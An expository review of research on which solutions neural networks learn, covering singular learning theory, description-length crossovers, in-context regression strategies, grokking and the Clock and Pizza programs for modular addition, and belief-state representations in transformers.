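Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes this trade-off for a Bayesian learner. The learner starts with a probability for every setting of the weights. After n samples, it multiplies each probability by e^(−n × loss), where the loss is an average negative log-probability in nats, such as cross-entropy, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Near a given solution, settings whose loss is higher by less than about 1/n keep most of their probability, while much worse settings lose nearly all of it. The total probability around a solution therefore depends on its loss and on the volume of nearby weights that do almost equally well.

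The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast this volume shrinks as the standard gets stricter. For small ε, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's is roughly proportional to ε^λ. In the two-weight colour-and-shape classifier with equal inputs, every setting with u + v = 1 has zero loss. Settings with a loss of up to ε form a strip around that line whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the training data also included red squares labelled A, only (1, 0) would have zero loss. Settings with a loss of up to ε would form a small ellipse whose area is proportional to ε, so λ would be 1. The coefficient therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture. With d weights, it is at most d/2, and it is lower when some changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

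Setting ε to 1/n gives a volume of about n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm of the total probability around the solution then gives its cost:

cost = (loss × n) + (λ × log n) + smaller terms.

The solution with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. Suppose an accurate solution has a learning coefficient 5 higher than a simple one's, and a loss 0.01 lower. If the smaller terms cancel, the two solutions compare as follows.

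| Samples | Extra loss cost of the simple solution | Extra complexity cost of the accurate solution | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for the simple one |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Even |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | About 10^23 to 1 for the accurate one |

The simple solution is favoured until n/log n reaches 5/0.01 = 500, at about n = 4,170. Halving the difference in loss to 0.005 moves the crossover to about n = 9,120. If the losses were equal, there would be no crossover, and the odds in favour of the simple solution would grow as n^5.

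The formula is an approximation for large n, and the smaller terms can matter at realistic sample sizes. For example, if the starting probabilities favoured the simple solution by an extra 10 nats, the crossover would move from 4,170 to about 5,290.

The theorem behind the formula concerns Bayesian learners, which weigh all settings of the weights at once, whereas SGD follows a single path through them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the unproven hypothesis that SGD after t steps favours similar solutions to a Bayesian learner with n samples, where n grows with t. Training might then spend a long time near a simple but inaccurate solution, which worries them because such a solution may also be misaligned. A fixed dataset determines which solutions a Bayesian learner favours, so the theorem alone doesn't predict any change while a network trains repeatedly on the same data. SGD could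 also get stuck at the simple solution after a Bayesian learner would have switched.

### When less data protects against a bad cue

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, derive a similar crossover from the minimum description length principle. They vary the amount of data and examine networks at the end of training, so they don't need a theory of what happens along the way. If a model takes L bits to describe and its imperfect predictions cost an average of k bits per label, the total for N examples is L + kN. A complex model overtakes a simple one when

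N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (k_simple − k_complex).

This account predicts when a network will stop relying on a shortcut, an easy cue that works on the training data but may fail elsewhere. A standard example is telling waterbirds from landbirds by the background of the photograph. The background takes few bits to describe but is sometimes wrong, while the features of the bird take more bits but are more reliable. With enough photographs, using the bird's features saves more bits in encoding the labels than the longer description adds. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiment, every cue predicted the label perfectly, so on this account no amount of similar data would have made the network stop relying on colour.

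More data can also make a network less robust. If the most accurate model on the training data relies on a complex cue that won't hold in new environments, the network will learn that cue only when it has enough data. Marty and colleagues therefore predict that networks can be robust within a range of dataset sizes, large enough for the network to reject a simpler shortcut but too small for it to learn the complex cue.

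They tested both predictions on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to classify each digit as below 5 or at least 5. In the shortcut test, the digit's shape always gave the right label, while its colour matched the label 75% of the time. Encoding each label using colour alone therefore takes about 0.81 bits. If describing the shapes took 810 bits more than describing the colours, the network should switch from colour to shape at about 1,000 images.

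In the other test, Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. The images came from two equally common environments in which the colours had opposite meanings, so colour alone did not predict the label. But the last column of pixels contained a watermark, drawn from 50 patterns in one environment and 50 different patterns in the other. A network that memorised the 100 patterns could work out the environment, interpret the colour and predict every label, including the flipped ones. This method would need about 0.61 fewer bits per label than using shape, but it would fail in a new environment with unfamiliar watermarks.

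Marty and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on datasets of many sizes. To measure reliance on a cue, they shuffled that cue across the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. In the shortcut test, the networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape as the dataset grew. In the watermark test, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sizes, and the networks switched to the watermark as the dataset grew further. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across versions of the task. The networks switched to shape at smaller dataset sizes when colour was less reliable, and to the watermark at larger sizes when there were more watermark patterns.

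The theory predicted these points from the networks' own learning curves. To estimate L for a cue, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the other cues and calculated essentially the same quantity as Yang and colleagues' regret. A cue is "simple" by this measure if the network learns it from few examples. The result is still informative, because learning curves for separate cues would not obviously predict which cue a network uses when several are available. But it doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. The theory also assumes that each candidate uses one kind of cue and ignores the others, whereas the trained networks switched gradually and probably used mixtures of cues near the crossover.

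### General and memorised methods in transformers

Transformers can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using tasks each defined by a hidden list of eight numbers. Each prompt gave up to 16 inputs with their outputs. Each output was a weighted sum of the numbers in its input, plus noise, with the hidden numbers as the weights. The transformer had to predict each output from the earlier examples in the prompt.

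Two methods do this well. The memorised method stores the training tasks, works out how likely each one is given the prompt, and averages them weighted by those probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. The general method is ridge regression, which fits a line to the examples and shrinks its slope slightly towards zero. It works as well on new tasks as on the training tasks.

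In a version with one hidden number, suppose the only training tasks have slopes 1 and −1, the noise has variance 0.25, and the prompt contains one example, with input 1 and output 0.4. This example is about 25 times as likely under slope 1 as under slope −1, so the memorised method estimates a slope of 0.92. Ridge regression estimates 0.4/(1 + 0.25) = 0.32. If the true slope is 0.4, further examples will bring the ridge estimate closer to it, while the memorised method's estimate will approach 1.

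Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on few tasks used something like the memorised method, while those trained on many came close to ridge regression. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training data per task moved the transformer towards the memorised method below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it, even though the memorised method would have had a lower training loss there. Weight decay lowered the threshold, and making a small transformer wider or deeper raised it.

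In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues used singular learning theory to explain why a transformer trained on an intermediate number of tasks first approaches ridge regression and later switches to the memorised method. They reasoned that adding tasks makes the memorised method more complex, because there is more to store, and reduces its advantage in loss. They therefore expected the transformer to memorise from the start when there are few tasks, to approach ridge regression first when there are more, and to stay close to it throughout any practical training run when there are very many.

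In one experiment, a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights was trained for 150,000 steps on different numbers of tasks. With up to 128 tasks, it ended close to the method that memorises the training tasks, and with 362 or more it ended close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, its loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again. The loss was lowest after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks and 14,700 with 128.

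Carroll and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient by moving the weights randomly around a trained solution and measuring how much the loss rose on average. A small rise means many nearby settings do almost as well, so the coefficient is low. For transformers that ended near the memorised method, the estimate increased with the number of tasks. It passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where transformers began to approach ridge regression temporarily during training.

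This matches the explanation, but two other results fit less well. Above 32 tasks, the estimated coefficient of the memorising transformers stopped rising, perhaps because these models only approximated the memorised method. The Bayesian account implies that transformers must eventually abandon ridge regression for any finite number of tasks, yet those trained on many tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including too little training, limited capacity and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning, but do not settle on one.

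Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this kind of trade-off into numerical predictions. They studied regression, a classification task, and a task in which the transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. They modelled its predictions as a weighted average of the memorised and general methods, with weights given by

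log-odds of memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × (loss gap) − (complexity gap).

N is the number of training steps, and the loss gap is the memorised method's advantage on the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each method's complexity by compressing the code and data needed to run it and raising the compressed size to a power β. They then took the difference between the two complexities. They fitted only α, β and γ, and made predictions without looking at the transformer's weights. Their model explained 97% of the variation in the regression predictions, agreed with the transformer 92% of the time on classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the transformer's predictions about urns.

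The switch occurs when the log-odds are zero. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity gap would quadruple the training needed. Adding tasks widens the complexity gap and narrows the loss gap, so the switching time should grow faster than the number of tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues observed this. Wider transformers memorised more. The model accounted for this with a lower fitted value of β, but it can't predict the effect of width without such a fit. The researchers also supplied both methods in advance, so the model doesn't explain why transformers learned these methods instead of others.

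Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about whether transformers trained on many tasks eventually memorise them. In the urn experiments, even transformers trained on a large number of tasks drifted slowly towards memorising, which suggests that above the threshold memorising is delayed for a very long time rather than prevented. Raventós and colleagues had tried to rule this out by training a small transformer four times as long. The threshold did not move, but no finite run can rule out a later change. Part of the disagreement may arise because Raventós and colleagues measured the distance to ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues measured whether the transformer was relatively closer to ridge regression or to memorising. A transformer can get closer to both at once, and so look more like ridge regression by the first measure and more like a memoriser by the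 second.

The groups also disagree about the word "Bayesian". Raventós and colleagues call the general method non-Bayesian because it is not the best predictor for the limited set of training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that a Bayesian learner with an initial preference for simple methods would also choose the general method for a while.

### What gradient descent learns first

Simple solutions can also come first merely because gradient descent reaches them sooner. For example, a network can learn what two similar inputs have in common long before it learns how they differ. Suppose that correcting its output on one input also shifts its output on the other by 90% as much. If the two errors are equal, the corrections reinforce each other, and the errors shrink at a rate of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If the errors are equal in size but opposite in sign, the corrections nearly cancel, and the rate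 is only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, 20 steps leave 1.5% of the error in the first case and 82% in the second.

With many inputs, the same mechanism favours low-frequency patterns, which change slowly between neighbouring inputs, over high-frequency ones. A network fitting a wavy line tends to learn its overall shape before the small ripples. Stopping training early therefore leaves out much of the fine detail, whether it is real structure or noise.

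Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe similar results in several systems. Saxe and colleagues showed that deep linear networks learn the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs first. Canatar and colleagues found a corresponding order in infinitely wide networks, where the rates play the same role as 1.9 and 0.1 above. Small language models first learn which word tends to follow another, then longer word patterns, and later more complex structures such as nested parentheses.

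This offers a rival explanation for why the transformers approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. They might learn the general method first because it is quicker to learn, then switch to the memorised method because it has a lower loss. If so, SGD would not have to weigh loss against complexity as a Bayesian learner does. The measurements by Carroll and colleagues are consistent with both explanations. Learning speed is a less natural explanation for the results of Marty and colleagues, because they trained a new network at each dataset size until its performance stopped improving.

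Complexity does not always increase during training. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and much later finds a simpler general solution. The trade-off that Carroll and colleagues describe can explain this only if the smaller terms of the cost formula are included.

### Simple programs and short programs

The local learning coefficient and description length play similar roles in these theories but can rank programs differently. Daniel Murfet argues in *Simple versus Short* that a Bayesian learner's bias towards simplicity includes a preference for programs that tolerate errors. Murfet and Troiani (2025) develop the argument formally in *Programs as Singularities*.

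In one theoretical model, a universal Turing machine reads a program's code from a tape and may misread each symbol with some small probability. Programs with different error probabilities form a continuous space, in which ordinary programs are the points where every error probability is zero. Each ordinary program therefore has a local learning coefficient.

Suppose the machine misreads a certain symbol with probability w, and a single misreading makes the answer wrong. The chance of a wrong answer is then roughly proportional to w. In Murfet and Troiani's set-up, the loss grows as the square of that chance, and so as w². The loss stays below ε only if w is below about √ε, so the symbol adds 1/2 to the coefficient.

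Suppose the program reads the symbol three times and takes a majority vote. The answer is wrong only if the program misreads the symbol at least twice, which has a probability of about 3w². If w is 1%, the chance of a wrong answer falls from 1% to 0.03%. The loss is then proportional to w⁴, so w can be as large as about ε^(1/4), and the symbol adds only 1/4. In general, a symbol adds at most 1/(2(C + 1)) if the program can tolerate C misreadings of it.

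A longer program could therefore count as simpler. A program of 10 symbols that each affect the answer independently, with no protection against errors, has a coefficient of 5. If a program of 16 symbols could tolerate a misreading of any one symbol, its coefficient would be at most 4. With 10,000 samples, the complexity penalty would be 46 nats for the shorter program and at most 37 for the longer one.

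Such complete protection is hard to achieve, because the machine can also misread the symbols that carry out the vote. Murfet and Troiani's bound therefore covers only a chosen set of errors. In one example, a program checks whether a string contains the letter A. They list 30 ways to misread its code, and 24 of these, when they occur alone, never change the answer on six short strings. If only those 24 errors are possible, the coefficient is at most 6, instead of the general limit of 12. This does not give the program's coefficient when all 30 errors are possible.

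A Bayesian learner can prefer one of two programs that compute the same function because more of the neighbours of that program also work. It is unknown whether neural network training similarly favours error correction. *Simple versus Short* suggests looking at backup heads, which are attention heads in a transformer that take over when researchers disable other heads.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) partly reconciles the two ideas of simplicity. It constructs a code for the network and the data together, in which predictions that many weight settings can produce get short codewords, much as in the derivation of Valle Pérez and colleagues' bound. With n independent samples and a network that can represent the true distribution exactly, this code takes about λ log n more nats than encoding the data with the true probabilities. A low λ therefore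 means a short description in a code based on the network's weight space, but description length in an ordinary programming language may rank solutions differently.

Urdshals and colleagues also compared estimates of λ with how far they could compress Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion weights before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

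## Cases where the learned program has been read from the weights

Researchers understand the programs that networks learn for modular addition better than those for any other task. In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the modulus is 12 and 5 + 9 = 2. Researchers have read a program for this task from the weights of small networks, and can partly explain why training favours it.

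### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to fill in missing entries in tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about its size or order only from the equations. Later work used the modulus 113, which some accounts attribute to this experiment.

In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, a network trained on half of a division table got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely rose above chance before 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. They called this long-delayed generalisation grokking. The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. On a related task, with 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median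 delay by 40–50%.

### Addition by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) works out what a one-layer transformer computes after learning addition modulo 113. The network was trained with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these pairs in about 1,400 passes through the data and generalised to the rest after about 10,000.

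The program turns numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 5 becomes 150° and 9 becomes 270°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which gives (−0.87, 0.5) for 5 and (0, −1) for 9. It then adds the angles using two trigonometric identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87

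These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is the position of 2. The full sum is 420°, but removing a full turn of 360° changes neither value, so the sum wraps around without a separate step. The network then scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum, cos(60° − 30° × c). The score is 1 when c = 2 and lower for every other hour.

The neighbouring hours, 1 and 3, still score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. The network therefore runs the same calculation on several circles and adds up the scores. If each hour is 150° on a second circle, the neighbours of the right answer land far away from it:

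| Candidate answer | Score with 30° per hour | Score with 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" (Nanda et al., 2023) studied a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. The network represents numbers as points on several circles. On each circle, it scores a possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the right one, then adds up the scores. A 12-hour clock shows why several circles help. With one circle, an answer that is an hour off scores 87% as much as the right one. With a second circle, on which each hour is 5/12 of a turn, the best wrong answer scores only half as much. With a modulus of 113 there are 56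 different circles, or frequencies, and at frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves it k/113 of a turn. The network relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, where the right answer scores 1, but −0.990 at frequency 35.

### Evidence for the reading

Researchers test a reading like this with ablations, in which they remove or replace part of a network and measure the effect. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied had a test loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. They replaced 433 of its 512 hidden neurons with formulas, each made of sines and cosines of a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%. When they deleted everything from the output scores except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines of these frequencies, the loss rose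 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network gets by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

This description of the learned program is still approximate. Its five cosine terms account for 95% of the variation in the output scores, and 79 hidden neurons don't fit a single frequency well. But deleting what the description leaves out improves the network's performance, so the omitted parts don't perform the addition.

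Nanda and colleagues then used the five frequencies to examine earlier stages of training. For about 8,000 passes after the network had memorised its data, it gradually switched from memorised answers to the trigonometric program on the training pairs, while the test loss barely changed. The test loss dropped only in a later clean-up phase, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

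*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) also finds the program before the network generalises. It examines simpler ReLU networks, whose input weights form nearly square waves. The researchers extracted each wave's phase, or starting point in its cycle, and used these phases to build idealised networks. These reached 95.8% accuracy, although heavy label noise had left the original networks at 0.40%. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. Part of the improvement came from the researchers, who supplied the clean waves because they knew what the finished program looks like, but the phases came from the failing networks.

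### Why the trigonometric program wins

Memorisation and trigonometry both get every training pair right, so the training labels alone can't explain the change from one to the other. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the change to the size of the weights each method needs. Cross-entropy falls as the right answer's lead grows, which pushes the weights up, while weight decay pushes them down. A circuit, meaning a part of the network that carries out one procedure, is efficient if it produces a large lead from small weights. Even when every training answer is right, training can lower the total loss by shifting weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one.

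A delay appears only if the efficient circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two lookup tables, one right on the test data and one wrong. The delay disappeared when both tables were equally quick to learn. The simulated network never generalised when the table that was right on the test data was less efficient than the other.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data, because a memorising circuit has to store each new pair and the trigonometric one doesn't. Suppose that, for a given lead, memorising needs 0.02 units of squared weight per pair, while trigonometry needs 30 units in total. The two requirements are equal at 1,500 pairs, and below that weight decay favours memorising. Marty and colleagues derived the same kind of crossover from description length, which is measured in bits rather than squared weight.

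Varma and colleagues used their theory to predict that networks that had generalised would stop doing so if trained further on too little data, which they called ungrokking. To test this, they took networks that had generalised perfectly with a modulus of 113 and kept training them on a small part of the same data. When that part was below a critical size, test accuracy fell to almost zero, although the networks had seen no new examples. As they had also predicted, the strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. They then trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with partial generalisation, which their theory allowed but did not require, and one reached 83% test accuracy.

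Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, because the best-known run by Power and colleagues didn't use any, though Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without some form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues suggest that the optimiser's implicit bias towards large margins has an effect similar to weight decay's, but slower. That would fit the longer delays seen with weaker weight decay, but they did not test it.

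Other researchers explain the delay without mentioning circuits. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute it to the size of the weights. Large weights can give a low training loss, but the test loss is low only when the weights are of intermediate size, so a network that starts with large weights generalises late. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, so a long delay is not evidence that a model has discovered an algorithm.

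### Deriving the program from the set-up

Efficiency explains why a general method can beat memorisation, but not why that method uses waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived the waves mathematically in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. They start from the maximum-margin solution, which makes the right answer's smallest lead over any wrong answer as large as possible for weights of a fixed total size. Training with a very weak penalty on the weights approaches this solution if it finds the best solution available.

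Each hidden neuron in Morwani and colleagues' network has three lists of weights: one for the first number, one for the second and one for the answer. Any such list can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. They proved that a neuron's average contribution to the lead comes from multiplying the strengths of its three waves at each frequency and adding the products.

Because the three strengths are multiplied, the total is larger when a neuron concentrates on one frequency. Suppose the squares of all the strengths must add up to 1. With a single frequency, the three strengths are 0.577 each and their product is 0.192. With two frequencies in equal shares, every strength is 0.408, so each product is 0.068 and the total is 0.136. The best neuron therefore uses one frequency, with the phases of its three waves lined up so that its contribution is positive. The full theorem is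 that every neuron in a maximum-margin network has a single frequency, and that every possible frequency appears in at least one neuron.

In this rare case, theory identifies one program among several that compute the same function. Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network that gets every sum right without single-frequency neurons, but its margin is smaller. When they trained networks under the theorem's conditions, the margin approached the theoretical maximum and almost every neuron came to use a single frequency.

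The theorem applies only to networks whose neurons square their inputs, trained with an unusual weight penalty on every possible pair. Because no pairs are left out of training, it doesn't explain how a network answers pairs it hasn't seen. In a ReLU network with an ordinary weight penalty and a modulus of 71, a typical neuron had about 90% of its power in one frequency, which is close to the prediction but not exact. The theorem also implies that a network with a modulus of 113 uses all 56 frequencies, but the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained used three to five. The derivation came after Nanda and colleagues had found the program, so it was not a forecast.

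In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) explain the smaller number of frequencies. They proved that a few randomly chosen frequencies are usually enough to score the right answer well above the others, and that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four frequencies at a modulus of 113 have at least a 50% chance of giving the right answer a lead of at least 10% of the maximum score. A modulus ten times as large needs six. In their experiments, the number of frequencies also grew logarithmically in networks that learned their own embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input symbols) or had more than one hidden layer.

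### Clocks and pizzas

The frequencies a network uses depend on the random seed. In four further runs of the same set-up, Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies {2, 9, 19, 31}, {40, 44, 53}, {31, 45, 49, 52} and {17, 32, 42, 51}. Multiplying every number by, say, 3 turns correct sums modulo 113 into other correct sums, but changes the frequency of every wave. Since the network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, only the random starting weights and the random choice of training pairs can make it use one frequency rather than another.

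He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show how the starting weights determine which frequency each neuron learns. They trained networks to add modulo 23, using all possible pairs of inputs, and analysed a simplified version mathematically. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts out strong and with its input and output phases well aligned grows exponentially faster than the rest and comes to dominate.

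Networks can also differ in the program they learn. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with a modulus of 59 and found a second program. They call the program that adds angles the Clock and the second one the Pizza. The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two positions. On the 12-hour clock, the average of 5 and 9 is a point halfway between the centre and the rim, at an angle of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, so the answer is again 2. For 1 + 1, the average is at 30°, and doubling it also gives 60°.

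The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. It can't distinguish between pairs of opposite numbers, because every such pair averages to the centre of the circle. For example, it can't tell 4 and 10 from 1 and 7, even though their sums modulo 12 are 2 and 8. Trained networks compensate by using several circles, which fail on different pairs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

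The architecture influences which program appears. The Clock multiplies values from the two inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from none, where every position gets equal weight, up to the normal level. As attention grew stronger, the networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher strength. The networks they compared all got every held-out sum right, so changing the architecture changed the probability of each program, P(π | T), without changing the function.

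Most of Zhong and colleagues' networks did not clearly use either the Clock or the Pizza. Among one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy, only 34.31% had embeddings that formed circles, and for deeper ones the share was between 6% and 12%. The cut-off for a circle was strict, so some of the others may have used untidy versions of the two programs. In other networks the embeddings lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left the programs those networks used for later study.

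McCracken and colleagues argue that the known programs are versions of a single abstract algorithm, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. On a 12-hour clock, several hours leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and several leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, but only 7 does both. In the networks, each frequency likewise narrows the answer down to a group of candidates that are close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in all the groups. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly hypothesises that Clock and Pizza networks both turn two angles into one, but by different intermediate steps. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, also use only a few frequencies.

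Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one program or two depends on how detailed the description is. The abstract description applies to more architectures, but we need the detailed one to predict that a Pizza circle will fail when the two numbers being added are opposite each other on it.

### Belief states in transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers to predict the next symbol from sources whose inner workings the researchers knew. The theory of optimal prediction describes what an ideal observer of such a source must track, so they could calculate what they should find in the transformers before looking.

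One example is a source that endlessly repeats three steps, producing a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin toss. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the source is gives each step a probability of one third. If the first symbol is 0, it came from the fixed 0 with probability 2/3 and from the coin toss with probability 1/3. The next symbol is therefore 1 with probability 2/3. If it is 1, the observer knows that the coin toss comes next.

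The observer's three probabilities are called a belief state, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both at the start and after the sequence 01. But the two belief states are different points in the triangle, because after 01 the observer also knows that the symbol after the next one will be 0.

For one of the sources that Shai and colleagues used, the possible belief states form an intricate fractal within a triangle. When they fitted a linear map from the transformer's internal activity to the triangle, they found the same fractal, which had emerged gradually over training. For another source, some distinct belief states gave the same probabilities for the next symbol. The pattern for that source was spread over several layers and did not appear in the final layer alone. The transformers had thus kept information about the more distant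 future, although the loss scored only the next symbol.

The experiment shows what the transformer represents, but not the steps it takes to compute that representation. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out some of these steps in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. An ideal observer updates its beliefs one symbol at a time, while an attention layer processes all the earlier symbols in parallel. They built this restriction into the equations for updating beliefs, and could then predict the attention pattern and intermediate geometry of one-layer transformers. To do so, they needed to know both the data source and the architecture. All these sources were small and artificial, and nobody has an equally complete description of the source of ordinary text.

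### Whether deep learning is a search for programs

Furman cites modular addition and image recognition as evidence for the hypothesis that deep learning is a tractable search for simple programs. In the second example, Olah and colleagues traced the connections inside InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found that its car detector combines detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Those detectors combine detectors for simpler shapes, and the network uses the same edge detectors to recognise many kinds of object. This structure of small, reusable parts fits Furman's definition of a program.

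Modular addition supports the claim that training can build a program out of parts and favour it over memorisation. It gives less support to the claim that training favours simple programs, because the quantities that predicted the outcome were the size of the weights and the margin, not program length. Power and colleagues also tried the formula x³ + xy² + y with a modulus of 97, which a programmer could write in one line. Their network never generalised within the allotted steps, even when it trained on 95% of the table. Furman claims only that the search is tractable, so it may sometimes fail, but the hypothesis then needs a way to predict which short programs training can find.

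Furman accepts that clean cases like modular addition are rare, but suggests that researchers may be looking at other networks at the wrong level. Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running Atari games, and found that disabling individual transistors revealed little about the software, although the chip was certainly running programs. Furman suspects that modular addition is unusual only in how easy its program is to read, because the network is shallow and strongly regularised. This answers the claim that messy networks refute the hypothesis, but it isn't evidence that large networks run programs, which is the point in dispute, because we know independently that a microprocessor does.

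A second objection is that large models may hold collections of heuristics, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect. Studies of how language models do arithmetic give mixed evidence. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues traced correct answers to many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), by Kantamneni and Tegmark, found that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by something like the Clock. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a neuron in a wave-based program also responds to particular ranges of numbers. Under Furman's definition, a collection of heuristics that combines small pieces would also be a program, though not necessarily a simple one.

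A critic trained in program synthesis objected to Furman's use of the term. Program synthesis has been a research field for about 60 years, and its methods usually search a restricted space of programs. Furman had contrasted deep learning with methods that build in the practitioner's assumptions, but the critic doubted that any work in program synthesis avoids such assumptions. Furman had also chosen "synthesis" to suggest constructing programs rather than trying them one by one, but trying them one by one is among the first techniques students of the field learn.

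Furman restated the thesis without the disputed term, as a rejection of the view that networks are black boxes that only approximate functions and whose weights have no particular meaning. The critic then asked who still disagreed. Furman answered that many practitioners do, and that the question matters for forecasts because, if deep learning approximates an ideal learning method, there is no reason in principle to expect a hard limit on what larger models can learn.

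The critic expected trained networks to be about as modular as living things or programs produced by simulated evolution, with many separable parts but also many fragile connections between them. On this view, training finds a fairly simple program but not the simplest, which is a more modest claim than Furman's comparison with Solomonoff's ideal learner.

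## Whether separate training runs reach the same program

*The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (Betker, 2023) argues that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves. Betker had trained generative models at OpenAI for almost a year and found that, with enough weights and training, nearly every model trained on the same dataset seemed to end up at the same point. Large image generators made the same pictures whether they were convolutional networks or transformers. Betker concluded that the architecture, optimiser and other settings affect only how efficiently a model reaches that point.

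The post contains no measurements, and taken literally, its claim conflicts with the experiments in which changing the architecture or optimiser altered what a network learned from the same data. Betker later narrowed the claim in an online discussion, explaining that "behaviour" meant a model's typical responses and that the networks had to share the same basic components. Suppose someone trains a transformer and a Mamba model (which processes text with a running memory instead of attention) on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and a second transformer on Reddit comments, stopping all three at the same score on a multiple-choice exam. Betker would bet that the two Pile models give nearly identical responses on average, and that the Reddit model's responses are quite different.

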